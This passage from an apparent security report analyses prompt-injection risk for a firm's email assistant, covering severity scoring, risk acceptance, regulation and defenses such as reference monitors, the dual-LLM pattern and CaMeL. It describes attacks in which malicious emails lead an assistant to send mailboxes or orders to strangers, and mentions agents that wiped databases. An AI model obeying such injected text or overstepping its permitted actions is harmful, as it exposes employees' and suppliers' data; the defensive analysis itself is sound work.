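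Moia and colleagues' CVSS scores show the same insensitivity. They describe nine ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions, from obfuscated text to attacks that another model writes, and all nine have the same vector and a score of 7.6. A malicious email that makes an agent run an attacker's code gets 7.1 in their analysis of an agent, but their general entry for that kind of attack gets 8.3. They also complain that an insider threat gets the same score in a firm's own data center as in a cloud provider's, where more people have access.

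CVSS's defenders can reply that the base score measures severity and shouldn't be used alone to assess risk, as the security company Rapid7 (2023) explains for version 4.0. Analysts can adjust the score with information about current threats and their own systems.

A second Copilot flaw shows how severity and likelihood can be reported separately. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists the same vector and severity score, 9.3, but also Microsoft's judgment that exploitation is "less likely" and an estimate of about 0.5% from EPSS, a system that predicts whether attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. The estimate is more useful than a label because it refers to a definite period. If it stayed constant, the chance over a year would be about 6%. But EPSS only covers flaws in the public catalog, so it provides no estimate for an assistant the firm built itself. It also predicts whether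 anyone will exploit the flaw, not how many attempts will succeed.

Older software has unreliable exploits too. To exploit a race condition, an attacker must get the timing exactly right, which may take many attempts. Checkmarx, another security company, scores a race condition that could give an attacker full control of a server. The flaw gets 8.1 in CVSS 3.1 and 9.2 in CVSS 4.0, which has a separate metric for conditions such as winning a race. The higher score seems reasonable, because a failed first attempt matters little if the attacker can keep trying.

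SSVC at least has an item for whether attackers can automate the attack, which would let them retry with little effort. The US agency CISA answered yes for the first Copilot flaw, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). CISA also rated the technical impact as total and recorded no known exploitation.

### Severity scores made for AI

Microsoft has a separate severity classification for AI systems. A prompt injection is Critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click something, it is Important. Microsoft also considers ease of exploitation but sets no threshold for how often an attack must succeed. Stealing a mailbox through the email assistant would be Critical because the assistant reads each message as it arrives.

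The same classification does use statistical performance for some other attacks. For example, someone might query a model to find out whether a certain person's record was in its training data. Microsoft counts this as a vulnerability only if the attacker can reach sufficient confidence or accuracy. The difference makes some sense, because an attacker who guesses wrong half the time about training data has learned almost nothing, while one who fails half the time at stealing a mailbox still ends up with the mailbox.

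OWASP is developing a score for AI agents called AIVSS. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced version 0.8 on March 19, 2026. It was still at that version in mid-2026, according to the security company Spektion. The score starts from CVSS 4.0 and adds an amount for the agent's abilities:

added amount = (10 − CVSS) × (*F* / 10) × *T*

AIVSS = (CVSS + added amount) × *M*

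*F* is the sum of ten ratings, each 0, 0.5 or 1, for properties such as autonomy, tool access, memory and nondeterminism. *T* ranges from 0.5 for a theoretical flaw to 1 for one that attackers already use. *M* is 1 if the agent has weak protections or none, and 0.67 if it has strong ones.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually changes the goal of an online assistant, which then gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is only 2.1. With *F* at 6.5 and *T* at 0.97, the formula adds 4.98 points, which raises the score to 7.1, or High. When the increase is this large, OWASP sensibly recommends limiting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory, because fixing the original flaw would barely help.

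OWASP says that assessing agents requires a shift from "exploitability" to "probability", but the formula includes a rating for nondeterminism and doesn't include the rate at which attacks succeed. If the assistant in the example ran with a fixed seed, the nondeterminism rating would fall from 1 to 0 and the score from 7.1 to 6.3, which would move the threat down a band to Medium. The assistant would be no harder to manipulate, since an attacker could still change his wording.

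Protections also have a limited effect on the score. If a filter reduced the success rate from 50% to one in a million, the score would fall by a third at most. OWASP calls this limit provisional and plans to adjust it as organizations report how well their protections work.

The formula also leaves little room for ranking. Of OWASP's ten worked examples, three are Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low before the formula is applied. Afterwards, seven are Critical and three are High. High scores are to be expected, because OWASP picked these as core risks and assumed weak protections. But a firm whose threats are nearly all rated Critical still doesn't know which to address first. OWASP also warns users against averaging the scores or treating 9.7 as worse than 9.4, because the distances between scores have no fixed meaning. That warning is hard to reconcile with a formula that adds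 and multiplies CVSS scores. The project is now working on an SSVC version, which would instead lead analysts to a decision through a series of questions.

### Should impact come first?

In February 2026, Microsoft argued that multiplying impact by likelihood doesn't work for systems used on a massive scale. Something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a global product, so calling it unlikely is falsely reassuring. Microsoft would set priority by impact alone and use likelihood to choose the response. Rare but severe failures may call for human review and manual escalation, while frequent ones need automated controls.

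The arithmetic in this argument is right, but it doesn't show that multiplying probability by harm fails. Suppose a product has five billion interactions a day. A one-in-a-million failure then happens 5,000 times a day. If each failure reveals somebody's private data and does $1,000 of damage, the total is $5 million a day. If 1% of interactions also contain a formatting error that wastes one cent's worth of a user's time, those errors do $500,000 of damage a day. Multiplication correctly ranks the rare failure first, by a factor of ten.

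The ranking would be the same per interaction, because both failures come from the same five billion interactions. Problems arise when someone rates a one-in-a-million risk as "low" without saying one in a million of what, or compares it with a figure counted in other units, such as fires per year. Counting everything in events per year solves both problems.

Three parts of Microsoft's argument survive this correction, though they support a more modest conclusion.

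Estimates of likelihood are often poor. A firm can find out what its mailboxes contain, but its estimate of how often somebody will steal one could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred, which would make the risk score, likelihood times impact, wrong by the same factor. Ranking by impact alone avoids this error but treats every threat as equally likely. Theft of the mail server would expose all 2,000 mailboxes, so burglary would rank above a prompt injection that exposes one, and few firms should spend their money in that order. The firm would do better to rank the threats with both a low and a high estimate of likelihood and see whether the order changes.

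Expected cost also doesn't show how bad a single year could be. Losing $1 million every year has the same expected cost as a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing $1 billion, but a firm worth $100 million would survive many years of $1 million losses and not a single $1 billion loss. The email assistant carries a smaller version of this risk, since one wording may fool hundreds of its copies in the same year. The firm should therefore assess its worst plausible year separately.

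Microsoft's best point is that teams feel pressure to dismiss severe risks as unlikely, which it treats as a reason to look at those risks more closely. A busy team has a motive to rate a risk "low" and move on, and nobody will be able to show that such a vague rating was wrong. Microsoft wants an explicit response plan for every threat. A firm could adopt that rule, and forbid anyone to close a severe threat just because it seems unlikely, while still multiplying likelihood by severity to score risks.

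### The email assistant, scored both ways

Suppose the firm estimates that one malicious email in a hundred gets the assistant to send a mailbox to a stranger. An analyst records the likelihood in the threat model as "1%, therefore low". The impact is high, so the risk scores Medium on the grid. The next entry is a lost laptop, which happens about twice a year and costs $5,000 each time. Its likelihood is high and its impact is medium, so it scores High, and the firm deals with laptops first.

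The analyst has compared a probability per email with a frequency per year. To put the mailbox on the same footing, she assumes 12 attack campaigns a year. Each consists of 100 different emails and has a 63% chance of at least one success. The firm should then expect about 7.6 successful campaigns a year, and its chance of getting through the year without one is about 6 in a million. If each successful campaign costs $50,000 to clean up, the scores change as follows:

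| Method | Stolen mailbox | Lost laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, with likelihood per email | Medium | High |
| Grid, with events per year | Critical | High |
| Expected cost per year | $380,000 | $10,000 |
| Impact alone | First | Second |

The 12 campaigns are a guess, but the firm can rank the problems without an accurate number. With these costs, the stolen mailbox ranks first as long as the firm expects more than about one such campaign every three years. It also ranks first if the attackers are less skillful. If each of the 12 attackers sent 100 copies of a single untested wording, each might have only a 5% chance of success. The expected cost would then be about $30,000 a year, still three times the cost of the laptops.

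Ranking by impact gets the order right without any of these assumptions, but it doesn't stop the firm from choosing the wrong response. An analyst who still believes "1%, therefore low" might class the theft as rare but severe and rely on staff to handle each case. Staff could investigate eight thefts a year, but each time the mail would already be gone. Whether the firm can undo the harm matters here as much as how often it happens. Microsoft recommends human approval before irreversible actions.

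The firm also needs to know the likelihood, not just the impact, to decide how much to spend. Suppose a filter would halve the success rate per email to 0.5%. A campaign's chance of success would fall by less than half, from 63% to 39%, because the attacker still gets 100 attempts. The firm would expect 4.7 successful campaigns a year instead of 7.6 and save about $144,000. On these figures, the filter is worth buying for $50,000 a year but not for $200,000.

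## Who may accept the risk that remains, and on what terms?

Even with the filter, the firm would expect 4.7 successful campaigns a year against its email assistant. Somebody has to decide whether to run the assistant anyway. In security, residual risk is the risk that remains after the chosen protections are in place, and risk acceptance is a recorded decision to run the system despite that risk.

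### Avoid, reduce, transfer or accept

Analysts usually list four responses to a risk, which match the options in Shostack's third question. The firm could avoid the risk by not letting the assistant send email, reduce it with a filter, transfer it by buying insurance, or accept it. Insurance transfers the financial cost but not all of the harm. An insurer may pay the $50,000 for cleaning up after a theft, but a supplier whose prices have reached a competitor can't make them secret again.

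Microsoft's 2008 ranking put acceptance last. That suits ordinary software, where a good repair leaves little risk to accept. Once the login form uses parameterized queries, the remaining risk is that a developer missed a query or that the database software has a bug. Both are much less likely than the original attack, and whoever finds either flaw can repair it. A manager who accepts the risk for now can record when the repair is due.

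After the firm installs its filter, the remaining risk is that the original attack still works, though less often. No repair is scheduled, so accepting the risk "for now" means accepting it indefinitely. The size of the risk also depends on how many attackers try. The estimate of 4.7 successful campaigns a year assumes a dozen attempts. If there were fifty, the firm would be accepting about twenty successful campaigns under the same approval.

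### What the NCSC and Microsoft advise

David C tells security teams and risk owners to expect prompt injection to remain a risk that no product can remove. He advises them to be wary of any vendor who claims to stop it. If a system can't tolerate that risk, he writes, it may not be a good use for a language model.

David C also explains how to work out the worst case. A confused deputy is a program that someone with few privileges can trick into using its own privileges on their behalf. Programmers can repair most confused deputies, but he calls language models inherently confusable. He therefore wants designers to consider what an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. For the email assistant, the worst case is that a stranger can search an employee's mailbox and send mail from it. The firm might still accept a small chance of this, as it accepts a small chance of burglary,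 but whoever approves the risk should know what the worst case is.

Microsoft seems more relaxed about residual risk in AI systems, which its February 2026 article describes as an expected property of nondeterminism, not a failure of engineering. But Microsoft tells teams to rethink a feature that they can't defend without unacceptable harm to stakeholders, and not to accept the risk by default. It also wants them to decide early which actions the system must never take, because some risks are unacceptable whatever the benefit.

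The two positions mostly agree in practice. Under both, some risk remains after good work, and a firm should give up some uses of a model. They differ on what causes the remaining risk. David C's explanation, that the model doesn't separate instructions from data, fits better than nondeterminism, because a deterministic assistant would still obey some malicious emails.

Microsoft's wording is also easy to misuse. A team could justify accepting almost any risk by quoting Microsoft on expected risk and skipping its advice about rethinking features. Perhaps nobody can build a model that never obeys a malicious email, but somebody chose to let this one search a whole mailbox and send mail without approval. That part of the residual risk comes from engineering decisions that the firm can reverse.

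Neither David C nor Microsoft gives a figure for tolerable risk or names who should decide. Critics could therefore object that firms will get used to the risk, and that the wrong people will accept it.

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Embrace The Red), the security researcher Johann Rehberger argues that AI companies are getting used to a danger because it has rarely hurt them. He takes the phrase from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had data showing that seals in the shuttle's boosters eroded in colder weather, but earlier flights had succeeded. NASA compared each new sign of trouble with what it had accepted the last time, not with its original standard. Its limit moved from cautious in 1977 to very risky by 1986, though nobody had decided to move it that far.

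The same could happen with the email assistant. At first, employees approve every reply. After a month without incidents, the firm stops requiring approval for replies to known suppliers, and after a spring without incidents, it stops requiring approval for any reply. Each step is a small change, but the firm might never have agreed to the final arrangement at the start.

Rehberger's examples of harm include agents that formatted hard drives and wiped a production database. He also points out that vendors sell agents while warning that those agents might compromise the user's system. This practice is weaker evidence of drift than the shuttle's history, because a company may ship a risky product after weighing the risk and deciding that the benefits are larger. A critic needs to know what the standard was to show that it has slipped, and few firms have written one down.

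Periods without a known theft are also weak evidence of safety. Even if the firm noticed every theft, a year without one would only rule out an average of more than about three a year, because at that rate one year in twenty would pass without a theft by chance. That would be good reason to doubt an estimate of 4.7, but three thefts would still cost $150,000. The firm might also fail to notice a theft, since the contents of a stolen mailbox are sent out as ordinary email from an employee's account.

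Public incident counts have similar problems. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that OWASP's 2026 list of risks for language model applications ranks prompt injection first, although it wouldn't make the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP attributes the low count to teams working hard to stop it, so that fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That is plausible, but counts would also be low if attackers had found easier ways to make money, and we can't tell from the counts which explanation is right.

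Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, asks whether anyone will care before an attack does enough economic harm to make headlines. According to David C, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, and it took a decade of compromises and data leaks to produce better defaults. He warns that prompt injection could cause a similar wave of breaches.

### The person who signs and the people harmed

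A purchasing employee's mailbox contains suppliers' prices, bank details and complaints about late payment. If the assistant sends this information to a stranger, the suppliers bear much of the loss. They didn't choose the assistant, may not know it exists, and gain little from it. But the person who accepts the risk may be the head of purchasing, who gets faster replies and a smaller backlog.

On the earlier estimates, the filter prevents about 2.9 successful campaigns a year and saves the firm $144,000, so it isn't worth $200,000 to the firm. But the figure of $50,000 per theft covers only the firm's own costs. If each theft also costs outsiders more than about $20,000, the filter is worth $200,000 to the firm and outsiders combined, though a manager who counts only the firm's money will still turn it down.

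Rehberger makes a related complaint that vendors often make insecure decisions for their users by default. A user who never changes the settings has accepted a risk without knowing it. Warnings help only people who can act on them. An employee warned that AI can make mistakes could check a draft, but the firm's assistant sends its replies before she sees them.

### What the rules require in late 2026

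*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, has the most specific requirements. ETSI adopted the standard in December 2025, and national standards bodies had until September 30, 2026 to do the same. Companies don't have to follow such a standard unless a law or contract requires it.

ETSI distinguishes developers, who create or adapt an AI system, from system operators, who deploy it. The firm is an operator, and it is also a developer if it built the assistant around a rented model. Operators must choose controls in line with their "corporate risk tolerance" and may take cost into account. ETSI acknowledges that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite these controls. So the firm may accept the remaining risk, up to a limit it sets itself.

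ETSI requires developers to tell operators about threats they can't resolve, and operators to tell end-users, in this case the employees. The notice should describe the risks and their potential impact, and recommend what to do about them.

The suppliers are in a weaker position. They seem to belong to the group ETSI calls "affected entities", which includes people who never use the system. Operators don't have to warn this group about unresolved threats, and ETSI only recommends that developers and operators support affected entities during and after an incident. A firm could therefore follow every requirement about unresolved threats without telling its suppliers that a stranger might be able to extract their letters.

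The EU's AI Act takes more account of the people harmed. Its rules on risk management, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, concern risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, not the company's losses. The provider of a high-risk system must eliminate or reduce these risks through design as far as technically feasible, add controls for those it can't eliminate, and give those who deploy the system the information they need. These measures must leave a residual risk, for each hazard and for the system as a whole, that "is judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify who judges this, but presumably the provider does, since it bears the duty.

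One paragraph limits the article to risks that providers can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. Prompt injection seems to fall within that limit because providers can mitigate it. A provider might argue that it doesn't because nobody can eliminate it, but the paragraph requires only one or the other.

Article 9 also requires providers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand. Such thresholds suit attacks that work only some of the time, and defining them in advance makes it harder for a provider to quietly adjust its limit to fit the result. But the article doesn't set the thresholds and only requires them to suit the system's purpose.

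None of this applies yet. Under amendments made this year, the high-risk rules start on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards were late. The only one published so far for high-risk systems covers quality management. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU mainly gained time.

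Even after those dates, Article 9 probably won't cover an assistant that answers suppliers. It would probably cover the recruiter's CV-scoring system in David C's example, because Annex III includes systems that evaluate job candidates. The Act can therefore cover a flaw in one product but not the same flaw in another.

American guidance is less complete. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is adapting its general catalog of security controls to AI. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists planned versions for language model assistants, single agents and groups of agents. (A September 2026 executive order required US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".) So far, NIST has listed only a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, so a firm with an email assistant has no finished set of these controls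 to follow.

NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), which gives guidelines for managing cybersecurity risk in AI systems, is also a preliminary draft. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI agents, which also describes ways to mitigate the attacks and manage their consequences. Comments close on December 18. A taxonomy can help a firm describe a risk, but not decide whether to accept it.

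### Why a failure rate is not enough

Safety engineers routinely accept residual risk, and they often put a number on it. Aviation regulators, for example, want any failure that would destroy an airliner to be rarer than about once in a billion flight hours. With a similar target for the email assistant, the person who signs would be agreeing to a specific level of risk.

A target of this kind limits an average:

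failure rate = Σ *P*(*x*) *f*(*x*)

Here *x* is a situation the system may meet, *P*(*x*) is how often that situation arises, and *f*(*x*) is the chance that the system fails in it. For a part that wears out, *P* depends on things like weather and load, which aren't chosen to make the part fail. An attacker seeks out situations where *f* is high, so *P* changes as soon as he learns something about *f*.

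Suppose the firm sets a target of one harmful action per million emails, and tests show that the assistant meets it on ordinary mail. If each of the 2,000 employees receives 50 emails a day for 250 days, the assistant reads 25 million emails a year, and the firm should expect 25 harmful actions. If an attacker then finds a wording that works half the time and sends it to every employee, he causes about 1,000 harmful actions in a morning, even though the failure rate on ordinary mail is still one in a million.

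A numerical target makes sense for accidents, such as when an honest supplier's question leads the assistant to reveal an internal discussion. For attacks, the firm can set a pass mark for a test, such as "no more than 3 of 40 attacks may succeed, with 200 practice attempts each". A pass mark helps the firm decide whether to release a version of the assistant, but it doesn't predict how many thefts will follow.

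Another principle from safety engineering, ALARP, carries over better. It requires a risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which in British practice means reducing it until the next step would cost grossly more than it is worth. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* connects the Act's acceptable residual risk to this principle. A filter that costs $200,000 and saves $144,000 fails an ordinary cost-benefit test, but its cost is hardly grossly more than its benefit, so under ALARP the firm would probably have to buy it. ALARP still depends on a rough estimate of the benefit, but the firm must justify each protection it leaves out and can't use one low average to excuse them all.

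### An acceptance record for the email assistant

Anyone who signed an accurate record for the assistant as it stands would be accepting about five successful thefts a year. These would cost the firm about $237,000, plus whatever the suppliers lose. Few executives would sign that, which is a good reason to write the record before launch.

Suppose the firm changes the search tool so that it returns only mail exchanged with the person the assistant is answering. An attacker now has to pose as a supplier, and he can get only that supplier's correspondence. The firm estimates the damage at $5,000 per theft, including the supplier's losses. Even if attacks succeed as often as before, the expected cost falls to about $24,000 a year. The record might then read:

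| Entry | What the firm writes |
|---|---|
| What can happen | Someone posing as a supplier gets the assistant to send him that supplier's prices, contacts and bank details |
| How often, by estimate | About five times a year if a dozen skilled attackers try, and less than once if each sends copies of one untested wording |
| Basis for the estimate | Tests on the exact model version in use, with the date, the number of attempts and the attacks that worked |
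| Who bears it | Mainly the supplier; also the employee whose name is on the email, and the firm |
| What limits it | The restricted search tool, the filter, and an alert when tool calls fail repeatedly |
| What nobody may accept | Any way for the assistant to send a whole mailbox or make a payment |
| Pass mark | No more than 3 of 40 test attacks succeed |
| Who signs | The chief operating officer, after hearing from the head of purchasing and the privacy officer |
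| Until when | Six months from signing; after that, the assistant only drafts replies until someone signs again |
| What reopens it | A new model version, a new tool or data source, a published attack that might work here, or any theft |

The alert on failed tool calls follows David C's advice. He expects attackers to need several tries to refine an attack, so the failed calls may reveal it early. The alert won't help against an attacker who practices on their own copy of the system.

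The head of purchasing shouldn't sign for the remaining risk alone, because her department gets most of the benefit. The chief operating officer also answers for the losses and can switch the assistant off. The privacy officer can speak for the suppliers but can't consent for them. The firm could tell the suppliers about the assistant and offer them an address that only people read, which goes further than ETSI requires.

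A firm has to revisit its decision when the model version changes, because the old test results may no longer hold. ETSI requires developers and operators to rerun evaluations on released models they intend to use, and recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version that needs new security tests. For example, in Anthropic's coding tests, attacks failed against Opus 4.6 but sometimes worked against Opus 4.8 three months later. A firm that started with Opus 4.6 and moved to Opus 4.8, 5, 5.5 and Fable 5.2 as they came out would have revisited its decision four times by November. It would need an automated test, and a contract that bars the provider from changing the model without notice.

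Giving the assistant a new tool can change the remaining risk more than replacing its model. If the firm lets the assistant schedule payments, attacks may succeed as often as before, but the worst outcome is now a transfer to a thief. ETSI requires firms to repeat their threat modeling when they add or change a setting.

New attacks are the hardest events to watch for, because nothing changes at the firm. Somebody there has to follow news of them and have the authority to reopen the record. In September, for example, Willison (2026) described an attack that Rehberger had found on a protection for Anthropic's coding agent, shortly after Anthropic had made that protection the default. NIST (2026) announced in June that a mathematical proof extending Gödel's logic to AI supports moving to continuous monitoring and updating of AI security.

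The six-month limit covers changes that nobody notices. At each renewal, the reviewers should compare the new test results with the pass mark in the first record, not with the results they accepted last time. If they want to loosen the pass mark, they should write down the reason and have the chief operating officer sign for that change separately.

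## What changes if the model is treated as an untrusted component?

Most entries in the firm's acceptance record depend on how often attacks succeed. The restricted search tool is an exception, because a thief can't use it to get the rest of the mailbox, even if he has completely fooled the model.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes that developers secure agents by treating the model as an untrusted component and enforcing every security rule outside it. Developers would assume nothing about how the model behaves or how well it resists manipulation.

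Operating systems already treat programs as untrusted components. A program that needs a file has to request it from the operating system, which checks whether the user running the program has permission to open it. The check doesn't depend on what the program is for or whether its author was honest. A hostile program can request any file, but it gets only the ones its user could open.

Under this proposal, developers can still train models to resist attacks. A robust model makes fewer bad requests, but the argument that the system is secure has to hold even if someone swaps in a worse model. The same limits apply whether an attacker has fooled the model, the model has made a mistake, or it is pursuing a goal nobody gave it. They would also cover behavior like Claude's use of link shorteners, which involved no attacker.

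### The parts that still have to work

The paper's diagram shows a security boundary between an untrusted system and a trusted computing base. The untrusted system sends requests across the boundary. The trusted computing base checks each request against a security policy, a set of rules about permitted actions and information flows, and then answers or refuses it.

The trusted computing base consists of the parts that must work correctly for the system's security to hold. "Trusted" means only that the system depends on these parts, not that anyone has shown them to be trustworthy. For the email assistant, the base includes the server's operating system, the program that runs the tool calls, and the policy. The model and most tools are outside it, but the restricted search tool is inside because it decides which mail to return.

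Within the trusted computing base, the reference monitor checks every requested action against the policy before the action runs. Anderson (1972) set out this idea in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson's panel assumed that some of these users would write programs to attack it. The panel required that nobody be able to tamper with the reference monitor, that the system always invoke it, and that it be small enough to analyze and test completely.

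The second requirement, now called complete mediation, is that every request must pass the check. The email assistant currently has no check apart from the limits on mailbox access, because the program runs whatever tool the model's output specifies.

The third requirement rules out using a language model as the reference monitor. Anderson judged one operating system of the time unsuitable partly because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, and leading language models have billions of parameters. A firm can still use a second model to look for suspicious requests, but should treat it as an extra filter.

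Anderson's panel also considered the alternative of having "tiger teams" break into a system and then repairing the flaws they found. Every team the panel knew of had broken in. The panel argued that a failed attempt would have shown only that the system's security was unknown. Nasr and colleagues reached much the same view of defenses for language models 53 years later.

### A worst case instead of a specification

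The analyst of the email assistant could not proceed because nobody could tell her what the model should output for every possible email. If she treats the model as untrusted, she can replace the missing specification with the worst-case assumption that the model may output anything. This is enough for threat modeling because text has no effect until ordinary software acts on it or a person reads it, and she can list the places where that happens. It doesn't help her judge whether a reply is good.

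Analysts already treat the browser of a visitor to the online shop as untrusted. For the email assistant, the analyst draws another trust boundary around the model. The model remains a process in the diagram, but she assumes that someone has already tampered with it, so she no longer has to work out whether they could. She focuses instead on the data flows that leave it. Brauchler (2024), in *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, calls a version of this approach "Models-As-Threat-Actors" because it treats the model as a possible attacker.

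The worst case also removes the need to know how often injections succeed. Suppose a malicious email fools the model with probability *p*. Let *s* stand for any sequence of actions that the reference monitor permits in response to one email, and *L*(*s*) for the loss it causes. Then

expected loss from one malicious email ≤ *p* × max *L*(*s*) ≤ max *L*(*s*)

The last expression doesn't contain *p*, so the firm doesn't have to measure the attack success rate if it can tolerate the worst loss that the monitor permits. If it can't tolerate that loss, it can forbid more actions or go back to estimating *p*. The formula covers only one email, so the firm also needs a daily limit on the number of actions the assistant takes.

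Forbidding another action can't increase the maximum damage the model could do, so a new rule doesn't undo the protection from earlier ones. Training doesn't guarantee this, because a new version of a model may resist old attacks better but new ones worse. A rule in the monitor also blocks the same request every time, so a fix lasts, as it does with a parameterized query.

In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) tested a monitor on the assumption that the model was already compromised. The test software waited for an agent's first legitimate tool call, then inserted the attacker's call itself rather than trying to fool the model into making it. The monitor tracked the whole session and refused certain combinations, such as reading private data and then sending something outside. In AgentDojo's four simulated workplaces, the monitor cut the success rate of data theft from 75–100% to zero.

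This zero mainly confirms that the software enforces its rule. Muruaga's test assumed that the model would comply, so rewording the attacks could not have made them more effective. By contrast, a better attack might have worked in Anthropic's coding tests, despite their 0% result.

Destructive or manipulative actions are harder to stop this way, because a single permitted call may be enough to carry them out. Muruaga's monitor compared each of these actions with a task description fixed at the start of the session, but 4.0% of the destructive attacks and 12.1% of the manipulative ones got through because they fitted the description.

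### The confused deputy

Programs were misusing their permissions on behalf of outside users long before language models existed. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, and choose a file for its debugging notes. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its home directory, so the staff had given it permission to write to any file there.

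The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer gave the name of the billing file as the place for his debugging notes. He had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records.

Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the company and the customer, and no way to specify which one it was using. He preferred to fix this with capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. The company would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would give it one for the debugging notes. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler. Having the compiler check for forbidden names would have been a poor fix, because the directory held other sensitive files and the staff might add more.

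The email assistant is in the same position as the compiler because it uses the employee's permissions while working on text from strangers. But Hardy's fix depends on the compiler's author, who can write separate lines of code for the statistics and the debugging notes and use a different capability in each. The model has no separate code for handling the employee's instructions and the supplier's message, which is why David C calls language models inherently confusable.

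He recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles*, from the security company NCC Group, extends this rule to models that read several sources. Such a model should get only the trust due to the least trusted author. For example, a model that reads its developer's instructions, a user's question and public product reviews should have no more power than a reviewer. The same limit applies to any second model that reads the first one's output, because that output may contain another injection.

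The rule would make the email assistant almost useless if it were applied strictly. A stranger can do nothing at the firm except send mail to the employee, so an assistant that had read a stranger's message could do nothing else either. Designers have tried to recover some of that usefulness by separating the part of the system that reads strangers' text from the part that acts.

### Two models and a controller

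Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed such a separation in April 2023. A privileged model receives the user's requests and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. Between them is a controller, which is ordinary software. If the user asks for a summary of her latest email, they work as follows:

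1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the email and store it under the name $VAR1.
2. The controller does so, but doesn't show the privileged model what the email contains.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1.
4. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2.
5. The privileged model asks the controller to show $VAR2 to the user.

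If the email contains an order to delete the user's mail, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't delete anything. It may produce a false summary, but the privileged model never reads the summary either. Willison's one exception is when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed list, such as "invoice" or "complaint". The controller can then verify that the answer is on the list and pass it to the privileged model.

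The two-model pattern has a gap that Willison didn't notice at the time. Suppose the employee writes, "Ana's last email gives the address of her warehouse. Send the warehouse our March order." The quarantined model has to find the address, and hidden text in the email can make it return a thief's address instead. The privileged model has no access to the contents of $VAR2 and instructs the controller to send the order there. The attacker has changed the data the plan uses without changing the plan itself.

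### Fixing the plan in advance

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs, including Willison's. All six follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

One of the simpler designs, plan-then-execute, needs only one model. In one example, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss, John Doe. Before reading anything else, the assistant commits to reading today's calendar and sending an email to John Doe's address, leaving only the body of the email blank. The software then lets the assistant carry out only these two steps.

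Someone who plants instructions in a calendar entry can't add a third step or change the recipient, because the assistant fixed the steps and the recipient before it read the entry. They can still change what the email says, and the boss may believe it. How much this matters depends on the task, since a false meeting time is a nuisance but false bank details could be expensive.

### How CaMeL works

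Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", in 2025. It combines a fixed plan with Willison's two models and tracks where every piece of data came from. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) credits its designers with finding the gap in his own pattern and explains how they closed it.

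For the request about Ana's warehouse, the privileged model sees only the employee's words. It writes its plan as a short program, which might look like this:

```
message = last_email_from("Ana")
address = quarantined_model("Find the warehouse's address", message)
order = find_document("March order")
send_email(to=address, attachment=order)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time. After the first line, it labels the message with its source and the people who may read it. CaMeL's designers call these labels capabilities. They describe a piece of data but, unlike Hardy's tokens, don't by themselves grant permission to do anything.

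On the second line, the quarantined model reads the message and returns an address. The address came from the message, so the interpreter marks it as untrusted too. The third line fetches the order from the firm's files, and the interpreter labels the order with its permitted readers.

Before the interpreter runs the last line, it applies the policy for sending email, a small function that examines the arguments and their labels and then allows or denies the call. If the policy allows sending only to trusted recipients and the employee doesn't already trust the warehouse's address, the interpreter stops and prompts her to approve it. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, an injection that reaches the quarantined model can't issue instructions to the privileged one. It can only change the value of a variable, and the policy can check where that value came from.

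*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) expresses this protection mathematically. Its central property is noninterference, which means that if a value passes the check for being trusted, no change to the untrusted text could have altered it. This covers every possible injection, including attacks that nobody has written yet and that testing would therefore miss.

But the protection covers only what the policy checks. In that paper's email example, the policy requires the subject and body, but not the recipient's address, to be trusted, so an attacker could redirect the message but not rewrite it. A policy that checked only the recipient would let him rewrite the message instead. For the March order, the firm would want to check both the recipient and the list of permitted readers. Somebody has to write all these policies, which is one of CaMeL's main drawbacks.

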